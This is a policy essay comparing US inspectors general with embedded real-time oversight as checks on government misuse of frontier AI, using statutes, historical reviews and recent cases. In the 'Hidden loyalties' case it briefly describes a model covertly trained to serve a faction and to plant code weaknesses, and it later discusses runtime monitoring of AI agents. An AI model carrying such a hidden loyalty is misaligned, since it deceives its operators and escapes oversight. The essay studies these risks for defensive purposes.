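# Inspectors general and real-time oversight as checks on government misuse of frontier AI

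## What inspectors general do, and what they would have to stop

An inspector general (IG) heads an independent audit and investigation office inside a US federal agency, and reports to the head of that agency and to Congress. IGs look for fraud, waste and abuse in government programs. They mostly review decisions after officials have carried them out, and they cannot veto a decision.

An IG's remit already covers whatever the agency does with AI, including frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. IGs are therefore the default internal check on misuse, which here means officials using AI for unlawful or anti-democratic ends, not accidents or AI systems acting against their operators. It is doubtful that they are an adequate check, mainly because of timing. An auditor who finds a padded invoice a year late can often still recover the money, but it is much less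 clear what an auditor could do a year after officials had used an AI system to break up the political opposition. The main alternative is to place overseers inside the operation, where they would see decisions as officials make them and could perhaps halt some.

### Where the office comes from

Congress gave the State Department an IG in 1959, and the Kennedy administration created one for Agriculture in 1962, but the modern office dates from the 1970s. Congressional investigators had found widespread mismanagement and weak internal auditing at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare. A House committee recommended putting all of the department's auditors and investigators under one official who would report directly to the Secretary and run no programs. Congress adopted that model for the department in 1976, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors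 General in the Federal Government* (2026). The *Inspector General Act of 1978* extended it to 12 agencies. The Senate committee behind the bill wanted to end the conflict of interest that arises when auditors answer to the person whose programs they audit.

The Defense Department was not among the 12. The 1978 Act required only periodic reports from the Secretary of Defense and a study of the department's existing watchdogs, and it excluded certain intelligence matters from the study. The department got a statutory IG in 1982. The Act is now in chapter 4 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code, reworded and renumbered. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted 70 statutory IGs, 63 under the Act and seven under separate statutes. The President nominates half of the 70, subject to Senate confirmation, and agency heads appoint the rest.

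### One audit from start to finish

IGs conduct audits, evaluations and investigations. A performance audit examines whether a whole program works and follows the rules. An evaluation (or inspection) usually covers something narrower, such as one facility, and needs less evidence and documentation. An investigation looks into whether a particular employee, contractor or grantee did something wrong, and can lead to prosecution or dismissal. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of veterans' waiting times for medical care. The Veterans Affairs IG audited waiting times across a regional network of hospitals, inspected access to care at a single facility, and investigated employees who had allegedly manipulated the figures.

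Suppose the Defense Department's IG wants to know whether a military command follows the department's rules when it uses a language model to search intelligence files containing Americans' messages. This would be a compliance audit, which checks conduct against existing laws, rules and procedures. It might be prompted by a statutory mandate, a request from Congress or the IG's own concerns. The office typically begins by sending the command a letter describing what the auditors will examine, then holds an opening meeting, so the people under audit know about it before the auditors have gathered much evidence.

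The auditors then begin fieldwork, in which they request records, interview staff and test a sample of cases. In this case they would request the audit logs, which record what people asked the model, what it produced and which tools it used, and they would compare a sample of searches with the written authorizations. They then draft their findings and recommendations and send the draft to the command for comment, commonly allowing about a month. The final report normally includes the agency's reply, whether or not the agency agrees. Section 404 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires IGs to follow standards for this work set by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency.

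Once the IG sends a final recommendation to the agency head, the IG's office has three days to post it online, unless the law forbids disclosure, as it would for much of a classified program. The agency has six months from the report to decide how to respond to the findings and 12 months from the report to complete its response. A 1994 law, printed beneath section 405 in the U.S. Code, sets both agency deadlines. If the agency misses the 12-month deadline, the IG mentions this in each semiannual report until the agency acts. The agency can also close the matter without changing anything, because section 405 defines "final action" to include a decision by management that no action is necessary.

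### The powers an IG has, and the ones missing

An IG's strongest power is access to records. Section 406 entitles an IG to timely access to all agency material relating to the programs under review. This right overrides any other law, except a statute that limits access and expressly names the IG. Congress added to these rights in 2016, after a dispute over access. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General*, an article in the Texas Law Review, recounts that 47 IGs wrote to Congress in 2014 about trouble getting records from the Justice Department and two smaller bodies.

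An IG can also subpoena documents and data, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. But IGs cannot subpoena federal agencies and must get their documents by other means. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the IG is supposed to report the refusal to the agency head. An IG can therefore take a private AI developer to court for its training records, but if a government laboratory has the same records and its leaders are hiding them, the IG has to complain to those leaders and then to Congress.

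Much of what IGs learn comes from insiders. The 1978 Act allowed them to take complaints from agency employees about lawbreaking, abuse of authority or serious danger to the public, and IG offices run hotlines to receive them. An IG may reveal a complainant's identity only with consent or when the investigation makes disclosure unavoidable, and section 407 prohibits managers from retaliating. For an AI project, these complaints may matter more than any formal audit, since only a handful of engineers might know what a model was trained to do.

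IGs report to Congress by two routes. The slower is the semiannual report, which covers the six months to the end of March or September. The IG has a month to deliver it to the agency head, who has another 30 days to forward it with comments, so a problem uncovered on April 1 might not reach Congress this way until November 30. The faster route is the "seven-day letter". When an IG learns of "particularly serious or flagrant problems, abuses, or deficiencies", section 405 requires the IG to report them immediately to the agency head, who must pass the report to the relevant committees within seven calendar days. The agency head may attach comments but, as the Congressional Research Service notes, may not alter the letter.

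Seven days is quick by government standards, and it is the best statutory answer to the charge that IGs are slow. But the seven days start only when the IG finds out about the conduct. The review lag, which runs from the start of the conduct until someone able to stop it hears of it from the overseer, also includes the time before the IG finds out. The letter also doesn't halt the conduct while Congress reads it.

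Inspectors general (IGs) have no stop authority, which is the main gap in their powers. Their duties under section 404 are to audit, investigate, review, recommend and keep the agency head and Congress informed. Neither these duties nor the powers in section 406 allow an IG to order an agency to change course, withhold consent from a decision or suspend an operation. *Executive Privilege and Inspectors General* describes IGs' means of bringing about change as largely "norm-based, rather than formal": they publish findings, provoke anger in Congress and the press, and refer cases to law enforcement.

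Law enforcement is a partial exception, because an arrest can stop someone. An IG who has reasonable grounds to suspect a federal crime must report it promptly to the Attorney General, and section 406 lets the Attorney General authorize IG agents to carry firearms, execute search warrants and make arrests. But the Attorney General, a member of the President's cabinet, can suspend these powers after finding that an office has broken the guidelines for their use, and no court may review that finding. The powers are useful against a rogue official but much less so against misuse that the administration's leadership has ordered.

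Congress also kept IGs out of management. Section 9 of the 1978 Act, as reproduced by Justia, lets an agency head move related offices into the IG's office but not "program operating responsibilities" (the corresponding section of the current U.S. Code is 5 U.S.C. § 422). This restriction goes back to the 1970s model for IGs, which recognized that an official who runs a program can hardly audit it impartially. Having IGs approve each sensitive use of an AI model would raise the same concern, though we are unsure whether such approvals would legally count as operating a program.

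### Checking before and checking after

Public auditors have argued for decades about when to audit. In 1977 the International Organization of Supreme Audit Institutions, which brings together national audit offices such as GAO, adopted the Lima Declaration, a founding text of the profession. The declaration distinguishes pre-audit, which reviews administrative or financial activity before it happens, from post-audit, which reviews it afterward.

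According to the Declaration, pre-audit can prevent damage before it occurs, but it creates an excessive amount of work and blurs responsibility, because an auditor who has approved a payment shares the blame if the payment was wrong. Post-audit keeps responsibility with the officials who made the decision, may lead to compensation for the damage, and may prevent a repeat. The Declaration says post-audit is indispensable for every national audit office and leaves each country to decide whether its office should also do pre-audit.

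IGs fall on the post-audit side, with some qualifications. They comment on proposed legislation and regulations, GAO's standards allow for audits that look ahead, and section 404 doesn't require an IG to wait for a program to finish before examining it. An IG could start auditing an AI system in its first week of use, but the agency could carry on without the IG's agreement. Even an early audit therefore differs from prior approval, under which an action may not begin until a separate body has agreed to it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes prior approval for a government effort to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. A board with legal authority from Congress would approve or reject decisions such as training a new model or widening a system's permissions.

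The Declaration's case for post-audit depends on somebody still being able to repair the damage, and so does much of the IG statute. The terms that section 405 defines include "questioned cost", "disallowed cost" and "recommendation that funds be put to better use", and agencies must report how much disallowed money they have recovered. This design is sensible for overspending, but some of the misuse that worries people about frontier AI may be irreversible, because it may do harm, or bring a gain in power, that no court, legislature or election can undo. A harm can be irreversible in itself, as a death is, or become irreversible because the people who benefit have disabled the institutions that would have put it right.

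### Three cases of misuse

**Mass domestic surveillance.** An agency that already holds location data, messages and financial records could have AI models read all of them and sort citizens by their politics, contacts and weak points. Agencies have been able to collect such data for years, but reading it took analysts, and the shortage of analysts protected most people. Much of this is reversible at first, because a court can end the program and order the files destroyed. But once officials have used the files to blackmail a legislator, expose a journalist's sources or frighten a candidate out of a race, destroying them doesn't undo the harm. An audit would have to happen after the files are built but before they are used. It would also have to look beyond compliance, because a compliance audit measures conduct against the rules in force, and officials may have obtained a legal opinion that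 permits the program. IGs have some room to do this, since their mandate covers "abuses" as well as violations of law.

**Hidden loyalties.** Someone with access to a model's training could teach it to covertly serve a particular person or faction while otherwise behaving normally. For instance, it might write code that works for everyone but contains a weakness known only to the person or faction it serves. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that developers could misuse a model while it is still in internal use, so this danger begins before any public release. Engineers can withdraw the altered model and retrain as long as a clean earlier version exists and few agencies rely on the new one. Recovery gets harder as the model spreads into military planning, procurement or network defense, and harder still if engineers use it to help build and test its successors, which might inherit the loyalty.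 The gain in power becomes irreversible when its beneficiary controls enough of the government's systems to block their removal, or when investigators have no trustworthy system left to check the others. Reviewing contracts and approvals might not reveal the loyalty, since they could all be genuine.

**AI-run forces or cyber tools turned on domestic opponents.** A leader who wants to use force against a legislature, a protest movement or a rival party has always needed people to carry out the orders, and some of them may refuse. AI-directed drones, or AI agents that break into an opponent's networks, would reduce how many people the leader needs. Deaths are immediately irreversible, and the political result becomes irreversible too if the operation stops the legislature from meeting, detains judges or candidates, or disables communications long enough to settle an election. After that, the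 bodies that would receive an IG's report may no longer be able to act on it. This is the hardest case for after-the-fact review, and even a seven-day letter could come too late.

Investigators would have different amounts of time to detect misuse in the three cases. Surveillance and hidden loyalties may have long preparatory stages in which an investigator could find them, whereas an attack with AI-run forces might be discoverable only while it is being prepared. Whether audits work therefore has to be judged separately for each case.

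### Which inspector general would be responsible

No IG is dedicated to frontier AI. Congress has sometimes created special IGs with temporary mandates to cover a single subject across several agencies, but none was operating when the Congressional Research Service updated its primer in August 2026. By December there was no sign that Congress had created one for AI. Responsibility for a project would therefore fall to the IG of the agency that ran or paid for it.

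The Defense Department's IG would oversee a project that the department runs or contracts out, although the Secretary may prohibit audits that touch on intelligence or operational plans. Under section 408, this IG can subpoena witnesses as well as documents, which would be particularly useful against a contractor because the IG could compel the company's engineers to testify. The witnesses cannot be federal employees, and the Attorney General must have seven days' notice. The National Security Agency has a separate IG. The Energy Department's IG would oversee a project in that department's national laboratories, and the CIA's IG, who works under a different statute, would oversee one at the CIA. The intelligence community's IG covers programs under the Director of National Intelligence. The Executive Office of the President has no statutory IG, which would leave a serious gap if the White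 House ran a project directly. IGs also generally cannot audit a company that develops frontier models without federal money or contracts.

A large national project would probably involve several of these bodies, and IGs generally cannot follow a program across agency lines. In Afghanistan, for example, the special IG for reconstruction could audit the whole government's effort to train Afghan forces, while the Defense Department's IG could examine only the Pentagon's part. Some proposals would give an AGI project a special IG for the same reason. Without one, the Energy Department's IG might see how a model was trained and the Pentagon's IG might see how commanders used it, but neither could audit the whole project.

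## The case that inspectors general can restrain misuse

Defenders of IGs argue that officials find it hard to continue a misuse once Congress, prosecutors and the public know about it, and that an IG is better placed than any other outsider to find out. This argument depends mainly on IGs' access to information and doesn't require them to have veto power. Sinnar (2012), in *Inspectors General and National Security Oversight*, notes that IGs can see classified files, including material that the government could keep from a judge by claiming the state secrets privilege. Someone who suspected an agency of running an AI model over their messages would probably lose in court because they could not prove that the search had happened, whereas an IG could start by asking for the audit logs.

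### Five reviews after September 11

Some of the best evidence that this access protects people comes from *Protecting Rights from Within?*, a 2013 Stanford Law Review article by Shirin Sinnar, a law professor at Stanford. The article examines five reviews by the IGs of four agencies. The Justice Department's IG investigated the detention of hundreds of Muslim immigrants after September 11, 2001, and the FBI's collection of phone and email records. The CIA's IG investigated the agency's interrogations of terrorism suspects. Homeland Security's IG investigated the transfer of a Canadian citizen, Maher Arar, to Syria, and the Defense Department's investigated military monitoring of protests. These cases were prominent controversies, not a random sample, so they are better evidence of what an IG can achieve than of how often IGs achieve it.

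Sinnar compared the reviews on whether they made secret practices public, identified wrongdoing (including wrongdoing that broke no law), brought relief to victims, held officials to account, and changed the rules to prevent a repeat. The reviews did best on the first two.

The clearest success concerned the FBI's "exigent letters". On hundreds of occasions the FBI had persuaded phone companies to hand over customers' records by claiming that there was an emergency and that it had already requested grand jury subpoenas. Often there was no emergency, and the claim about subpoenas was false. The customers could not know this, and the companies had no reason to tell them, so nobody could sue. The Justice Department's IG exposed the practice in 2007, and the FBI then banned it. Sinnar adds that use of the letters had already dropped sharply once people knew that the IG was investigating. This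 suggests that IGs can limit harm before they publish, although agents had been using the letters since 2003. The same IG found that the FBI had significantly understated to Congress how often it used national security letters, which demand records without a judge's approval. Public interest groups had sued for this information and failed to get it.

The CIA case shows that a report can matter even when the public can't read it. In 2004 the CIA's IG reported that interrogators had gone beyond the Justice Department's already permissive legal guidance and waterboarded one detainee 183 times. The Bush administration kept the report secret, but it reportedly contributed to the Justice Department's decision to temporarily withdraw its legal support for coercive interrogation. Years later, Attorney General Eric Holder said reading the report had helped convince him to reopen criminal investigations.

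In a 2003 review, the IG criticized the immigrant detentions even though it was an open legal question whether the government could hold the immigrants for so long, and government lawyers had advised that it could. The IG also criticized the lawyers for not questioning the policy harder. There is little settled law on what an agency may do with a frontier model, so an IG willing to say that a lawful program is wrong would be useful there too. However, none of the five reviews evaluated whether the conduct violated constitutional rights.

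The reviews were much weaker on remedies. Most victims got nothing, though the detention report helped some former detainees win a settlement. The reviews led to consequences for junior and mid-level employees but largely not for senior officials, and agencies kept most of their legal discretion. The FBI gave up exigent letters and then asserted a new legal basis for asking phone companies for records. The Justice Department, under new leadership, approved harsh interrogations again. Sinnar argues this is because IGs depend on agencies and Congress to act on their findings, and politicians have little incentive to act when the victims are unpopular.

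Check and Radsan (2010) were more pessimistic about the same offices. In *One Lantern in the Darkest Night*, they reviewed the CIA IG's investigations before and after 1990, when the office became statutory and gained its own duty to report to Congress. They doubted that the change had done much to keep the agency within the law, and noted that journalists had often uncovered problems before the IG did.

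Defenders can reasonably argue that IGs' lack of power has a benefit. Sinnar thinks IGs are free to write harsh reports partly because they cannot enforce their recommendations. An agency that had to obey its IG would fight much harder over what the IG was allowed to see and conclude. If Sinnar is right, giving IGs a veto over AI deployments might reduce the candor that makes them useful now.

### A report the law required

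The five reviews took place under presidents who mostly left IGs in their jobs. A more recent case suggests that IGs can expose uncomfortable facts even under a president who has dismissed more than 20 of them. In *Inspectors General Live!*, Jack Goldsmith (2026), a Harvard law professor who once headed the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, bases his argument on the first "Lead IG" report on the US war with Iran. The Pentagon's IG, Platte Moring, published the report in September 2026 with the IGs for the State Department and the US Agency for International Development (USAID). President Trump had nominated Moring, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had endorsed the nomination.

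The report contains a good deal that the administration had not volunteered:

- The war had cost an estimated $33.4 billion by June 29, including $22.3 billion for munitions used and $3.7 billion for lost equipment, but not repairs to bases.
- Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed hundreds of buildings and other structures at US bases in eight countries.
- Damage to American diplomatic facilities came to about $184 million.
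- The Pentagon was unsure what its future posture in the region would be.

The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), as the report is called, also discloses that the full mission statement is classified.

The finding on munitions was the most awkward for the administration. The Washington Examiner's *Hegseth disputes idea munitions stockpiles are depleted during budget hearing* (2026) reported that Hegseth told a House subcommittee in May that it was "not true" that munitions were depleted. Moring and the other IGs, relying on the Pentagon's own acquisition office, reported "strategic inventory shortfalls" and bottlenecks in resupply. Trump and Hegseth had also suggested that weapons production was keeping pace with the war, but the IGs described persistent shortages of rocket motors, explosives and skilled workers. Trump called the claim of a shortfall "mostly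 fake news". A smaller conflict concerned whether hostilities had ended. *Government watchdogs to review Iran war* (Gardenswartz and Bull, 2026) reported in early June that officials still maintained that they had, but the IGs recorded that hostilities were continuing at the end of that month.

The Associated Press' *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles* (2026) points out that the press had already reported much of this information, and that in July Hegseth himself had given Congress a figure for the war's cost. But an official finding is harder to dismiss than an anonymous leak, particularly when it comes from the president's own appointee and cites Pentagon staff.

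Goldsmith says Moring published because "Congress required it." Section 419 of title 5 of the U.S. Code requires the chair of the IGs' council to designate a lead IG for an overseas military operation that lasts more than 60 days. The lead IG must send Congress a quarterly report and post it on a public website. Trump could still have fired Moring. Hegseth might also have invoked his power to block Pentagon audits on national security grounds, but Goldsmith considers it contestable whether that power covers these reports, and Hegseth would have had to tell Congress he was using it.

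Another of Moring's decisions supports Goldsmith's answer. Executive Functions' *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, published earlier in 2026, recounts that Moring froze a staff proposal to evaluate the targeting of boats that the administration suspected of smuggling cocaine. He wanted to consult the department's leaders first, and worried that the review "could become highly political". Unlike the war report, which was mandatory, the boat review was discretionary. Two decisions by one official don't prove much, and the topics differ in other ways, but they are what we'd expect if a legal duty gives a cautious IG both a reason and an excuse to publish.

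Trump had tried to stop these war reports in his first term. At a cabinet meeting on January 2, 2019, he complained that enemies read them and said they should be private and "locked up". He told the acting defense secretary, Patrick Shanahan, to end them. Glenn Fine, the Pentagon's acting IG, told senior officials that he had a statutory duty to write and publish the reports and intended to continue. The Federation of American Scientists' *IG Reports on Wars Abroad Unaffected by Trump Rebuke* (2019) noted within weeks that two new IG reports on the wars had come out as usual. That August, Fine released the seventeenth report in the series on Afghanistan, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Lead Inspector General for Operation Freedom's Sentinel* (2019). The White House removed him as acting IG the following year, but the reports continued.

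Section 419 doesn't cover domestic operations or mention AI. Congress could create a similar duty for frontier models, requiring an IG to report publicly every quarter on which agencies were using them, for what, and with what permissions. The IG then wouldn't have to decide each time whether asking was worth a fight with the agency's head. Someone would still have to check that the duty was being met. Newhouse (2026), in *Inspector general group announces pick to lead oversight of Iran war*, reported that the council announced its choice of lead IG only after a senator had asked about it.

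### Faster routes

Some IG procedures are faster than quarterly reports. The best-known example began on July 25, 2019, when Trump asked Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden, then a likely opponent in the 2020 election. At the time the administration was withholding military aid that Congress had approved for Ukraine. On August 12 an intelligence officer filed a complaint about the call with Michael Atkinson, the IG of the intelligence community.

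The law gives that IG 14 calendar days to decide whether an "urgent concern" from an employee appears credible and to send it to the Director of National Intelligence. The director then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. Atkinson found the complaint credible and sent it on August 26, the last permitted day. The acting director, Joseph Maguire, did not forward it by the September 2 deadline. The Justice Department had advised that it did not legally qualify as an "urgent concern", because the president's call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority. On September 9 Atkinson himself wrote to tell the committees that the complaint existed, but not what it contained. The administration released the aid on September 11, the committees received the complaint on September 25, and the public could read it a day later. The House impeached Trump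 in December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020.

Congress therefore learned of the complaint 46 days after the call. That is fast for a secret matter involving the president, and the misuse may have stopped partway, since Ukraine never announced the investigation. It is hard to say how much the complaint contributed, because members of Congress were already pressing for the aid. But the procedure worked only because an insider came forward and an IG was prepared to go around the director. An official could also reuse the Justice Department's argument and say that a complaint fell outside the statute if White House staff, rather than an intelligence agency, were misusing an AI model.

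IGs have also become faster at analyzing data. In 2020 Congress created the Pandemic Response Accountability Committee, a group of IGs, to oversee about $2 trillion in relief spending. Fine's fellow IGs chose him to lead it, but Axios' *Pentagon watchdog sidelined by Trump resigns* (2020) explains that his removal as acting IG disqualified him, because only a sitting IG could hold the post. The committee later built a data center that compared applications across programs and with other government records. In January 2023 it announced that applicants had used more than 69,000 questionable Social Security numbers to obtain $5.4 billion in pandemic loans.

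By then the government had paid out the money. In 2025 the committee estimated that checking applicants' details before payment could have helped prevent about $79 billion in potentially fraudulent payments. The analysts' tools would have been fast enough to do this, but the agencies left most of the checking until after they had paid. A similar tool could check every entry in an AI system's audit log every day, whereas a traditional auditor would check a sample. This would help an IG notice misuse sooner, though the agency would still have to choose to act on the warning.

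### Giving auditors technical staff

Detecting whether engineers have trained a hidden loyalty into a model takes different skills from spotting a stolen identity through data matching. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special IG for a centralized government AGI project, staffed with specialists in AI risk. Precedents include the Afghanistan office and the special IG that Congress created for the bank bailouts after the 2008 financial crisis. The new IG would check that the project followed its own safety rules and look for ways those rules could fail. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests following the example of a team at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, whose job is to attack the company's own alignment techniques and show where they fail.

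For legal authority, the proposal relies on a phrase in the Inspector General Act that lets IGs investigate "a substantial and specific danger to the public health and safety". Hastings-Woodhouse reads this as possibly covering catastrophic risks from AI, but concedes that it may be difficult to apply, because experts disagree about how likely these risks are and when they might arise, so a complainant could struggle to show that a danger was "specific". This problem seems less serious for misuse. An engineer who reported that officials were using a model to spy on a political party could describe it as a violation of law or an abuse of authority, without having to show any danger to health. The phrase matters more for accidents, which are the proposal's main concern. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves the concentration of power outside the proposal's scope.

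Recruitment is the harder problem. According to the proposal, neither IG offices nor GAO is likely to have the deep technical expertise needed to test a frontier project's risk management, and few people know both auditing and AI. It suggests hiring from other high-risk industries and from independent evaluation groups such as METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic. This seems feasible for a single office with a few dozen specialists, but staffing every agency's IG office this way would be much harder, particularly while the administration is restricting hiring in those offices.

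A less ambitious idea is for IGs and GAO to routinely audit the AI systems that agencies already use. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) says agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in the government's 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". GAO published a framework for auditing federal AI in 2021, but auditors often lack a standard file to examine. Caputo would require agencies to keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system used in an administrative action, recording its purpose, its test results, how staff monitor it and which version was running. Some updates to a model would count as changes to the rule it applies and would need a new legal process.

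Caputo also wants courts to defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards, under a doctrine called "deference to audit". That would give agencies a reason to welcome auditors, which no IG statute does. It would work best for systems that decide benefits or permits, because people can challenge those decisions in court. The operators of a covert surveillance program would gain little from deference, because they don't expect to appear before a judge.

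### What the argument has to assume

All of these successes depended on the misuse lasting long enough for someone to find it. The FBI used exigent letters for about three years. Even the Ukraine complaint, which moved about as quickly as the law allows, took more than six weeks to reach Congress in outline. An official who could complete the misuse in a weekend would have little to fear from either procedure except possible consequences afterward.

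Defenders must also assume that misuse leaves records and that the records survive. The FBI's letters were on paper, and the phone companies had received them. The CIA IG's staff watched videotapes of interrogations in 2003, but CIA officials destroyed the tapes in 2005. AI systems can record far more than a camera in an interrogation room, if the people who run them keep logging switched on and don't edit the logs.

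Finally, someone must later be able and willing to punish those responsible. This may be the weakest assumption. Presidents can pardon subordinates for federal crimes, and in 2024 the Supreme Court gave former presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts. The CIA interrogation report led to reopened criminal investigations only after voters had replaced the administration that oversaw the program. Officials who used AI to ensure they did not lose the next election would prevent voters from replacing them.

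## The case for overseers inside the decision

Advocates of embedded oversight, in which people or software monitor an operation from inside, worry most about misuse that would disable whoever was supposed to punish it. Their argument has four steps:

1. Frontier AI lets a few officials do quickly what used to take a large organization.
2. Nobody can undo some of the results.
3. An overseer's report changes nothing until someone with power acts on it.
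4. So where the results would be irreversible, oversight has to come before the act or during it, while somebody can still stop it.

*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, which the research organization Forethought published in July 2026, is a recent statement of the first step. Forethought expects governments to use the most powerful models in areas where only governments have power, such as the military, intelligence and criminal punishment. The friction of a large bureaucracy has always limited what leaders could impose on a country, and AI could remove it. Forethought cites reports that the US military used Claude in its raid on Nicolás Maduro in Venezuela and for targeting in the war with Iran. These reports show that frontier models have reached these areas, but both operations still needed a great many people, so the first step is mostly a forecast.

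The third step has more support. In a 2026 essay, the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, complained that oversight reports sometimes come out years later, "with the damage already done". One of its examples is a March 2026 audit by the IG for Health and Human Services, which found that a Medicare contractor had been overpaid by more than $4 million in 2018 and 2019. The contractor did not agree that it should repay the money, and the think tank expects that taxpayers will never recover it. The essay is about program performance and doesn't discuss AI, but its example shows that a late report can fail to correct even an ordinary overpayment.

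Taken literally, though, the third step is too strong. The FBI cut back its use of exigent letters once people knew an IG was investigating, before any report came out. The argument shows that after-the-fact review can't be enough for irreversible misuse, but not that an overseer inside the operation would succeed. It also doesn't apply to misuse that a court could still reverse, such as the early stages of a surveillance program.

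### The people who might refuse

Forethought adds that AI could replace the civil servants and soldiers who might refuse a plainly unlawful order or carry it out so slowly that it fails. It cites South Korea in 2024, where it says commanders' refusals "probably prevented a greater catastrophe".

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024, and troops went to the National Assembly, which could vote to lift the decree. Kwak Jong-keun, the head of the army's special warfare command, testified that Yoon phoned him as lawmakers were gathering to vote and told him to "drag out the people inside" (The Korea Times, 2025). The former defense minister disputed this account. Within hours, lawmakers broke through a blockade of soldiers and police and voted to repeal martial law (Kim, 2026, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*).

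In the clearest case of obstruction, the troops' helicopters needed clearance from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to fly over Seoul, according to I-CONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*. He turned down the first request at 10:46 p.m., 19 minutes after the declaration, and refused three times in all because the callers gave no clear answer about the flights' purpose. The helicopters reached the Assembly at 11:40. Other officers also hesitated or refused, according to Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025), and the defense ministry later honored 15 service members for refusing or delaying unlawful orders.

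But much of the chain of command obeyed. In September 2026 a Seoul court sentenced five former commanders, including Kwak, to between nine and 18 years in prison. The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026) reported that the court had found them guilty of offenses including sending troops to the Assembly and the election commission, and organizing teams to arrest politicians.

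Even the best-known refusal is now in dispute. I-CONnect had praised another colonel, Cho Seong-hyun, for telling his troops not to cross the bridge to the island where the Assembly sits. Prosecutors have since charged him over the deployment, and The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* quotes their view that his conduct "cannot be seen as refusal of orders". Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that they have evidence that he told units at the bridge to leave their firearms in the vehicles and take batons. An indictment doesn't settle whether he refused orders, but it makes him a poor example to rely on. Civilians also deserve some of the credit. Amnesty International describes thousands of people blocking military vehicles and helping lawmakers over the walls.

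The South Korean case therefore supports a modest version of Forethought's claim, because a few slow or uncooperative officials gained the Assembly some time. The colonel who controlled the airspace is the most useful precedent. The pilots couldn't fly over the city until he agreed, so he could delay them without commanding the troops or knowing the plan. Software that cleared military flights automatically would have removed that check, perhaps without anyone intending it. Embedded oversight would deliberately put people in positions like his.

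Another option is to train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. Forethought supports work on "law-following AI", which would obey the law and not just its instructions. Researchers still have to settle which laws should count and how a system should judge whether an action would break them. This training could help against a junior official who cannot alter the model. It would help less against leaders who can order engineers to retrain the model or can switch to a more obedient one, so someone outside those leaders' control would still have to watch for such changes.

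### Oversight of agents while they operate

Several legal and technical papers from 2026 also call for oversight during operation, for reasons largely unrelated to coups. They concern AI agents, which plan a series of steps and carry them out through other software with little human involvement. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) studied British and European regulation of online platforms, personal data, financial services and AI. They found that regulators mostly review information from firms after the event, which works badly when an agent's behavior is hard to predict or explain. They want reviewers to have live access to logs and test results, clear routes for escalating problems and possibly the authority to suspend a system. They think this is feasible only if AI does most of the supervising.

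Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, reach a narrower conclusion about the EU's AI Act. They argue that if a risk assessment finds the remaining risk of an irreversible action unacceptable, retrospective review is insufficient and a person should have to confirm the action before the agent takes it. Such actions include sending money or changing a live database. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) explains that software must intercept an agent's next step to prevent it, because software that reads the log afterward can only detect it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) tests an organization's claim to have human oversight by whether someone can intervene before the consequence occurs, a test that an IG's audit would usually fail.

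Nannini and colleagues also distinguish a permission system, which blocks actions that the rules forbid, from a system of authority, which makes sure that the right person has exercised judgment before a consequential action goes ahead. Permissions alone would do little to prevent misuse by a cabinet secretary, who probably has permission to do almost anything with the department's systems, so it matters more whether a second person has to agree.

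However, the papers mostly assume that the organization using the AI answers to an independent regulator. When the misuse comes from the top of the executive branch, the organization and its regulator may work for the same president. Human overseers may also be unable to keep up. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that real-time oversight is hard when agents work at superhuman speed and interact with one another, and that it can be costly enough to undermine the reason for using them.

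### Five layers, from weakest to strongest

Embedded oversight could mean anything from a visitor with a security clearance to a judge who can shut a system down. Forethought proposes logging, automatic flags and, for autonomous weapons, approval by several parties. Other authors describe standing observers and the power to halt a project. The proposals leave many details open, but a working arrangement might look like this:

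| Layer | Who holds it | What triggers it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident observers with live access | Staff of an independent board or an IG, working inside the project | A new or altered AI system, or anything odd in daily work | They question officials, alert their own office and recommend changes |
| Comprehensive logging | The agency, with a second copy held outside it | Every use of the system | Investigators can search a record that the agency may not delete |
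| Automatic flags | A court or a congressional committee | Software finds a pattern on an agreed list | A judge or cleared staff member demands an explanation |
| Approval by several parties | Two or more officials, at least one from outside the chain of command | A request to do something on a list of high-risk actions | Nothing happens until all of them agree |
| Stop authority | Operators for short halts, a board or court for long ones | A credible sign of misuse in progress | Operators suspend the system, and the board or court decides whether it may restart |

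Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security*, written during the Biden administration, suggests building on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. The board can see classified documents and question agency staff. Under the proposal, the board or a new body would also be notified of every existing or planned AI system in national security and give advice before launch. It could recommend that an agency stop using a system but couldn't require it to.

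The board has usually studied whole programs, and at the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of whom it identified as a technologist. It would need far more people to have observers sit with the operators every day, as resident inspectors do in some industries. IGs have started to do some of this real-time work. According to the Niskanen Center, the Justice Department's IG is monitoring the Bureau of Prisons' use of $5 billion in real time and has already pointed out risks. That is close to embedded observation, although the IG still can't block a payment.

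Forethought wants agencies to log their use of AI comprehensively and wants the law to treat the logs as federal records, which officials may not destroy at will. Legal protection matters because the agency may have the only copy. Government contracts with AI companies often require "zero data retention", meaning that the company keeps no record of what the government asked. Agencies also have a reason to keep poor records. Reed and colleagues point out that an organization creates evidence against itself by monitoring its AI carefully and can plead ignorance if it barely monitors.

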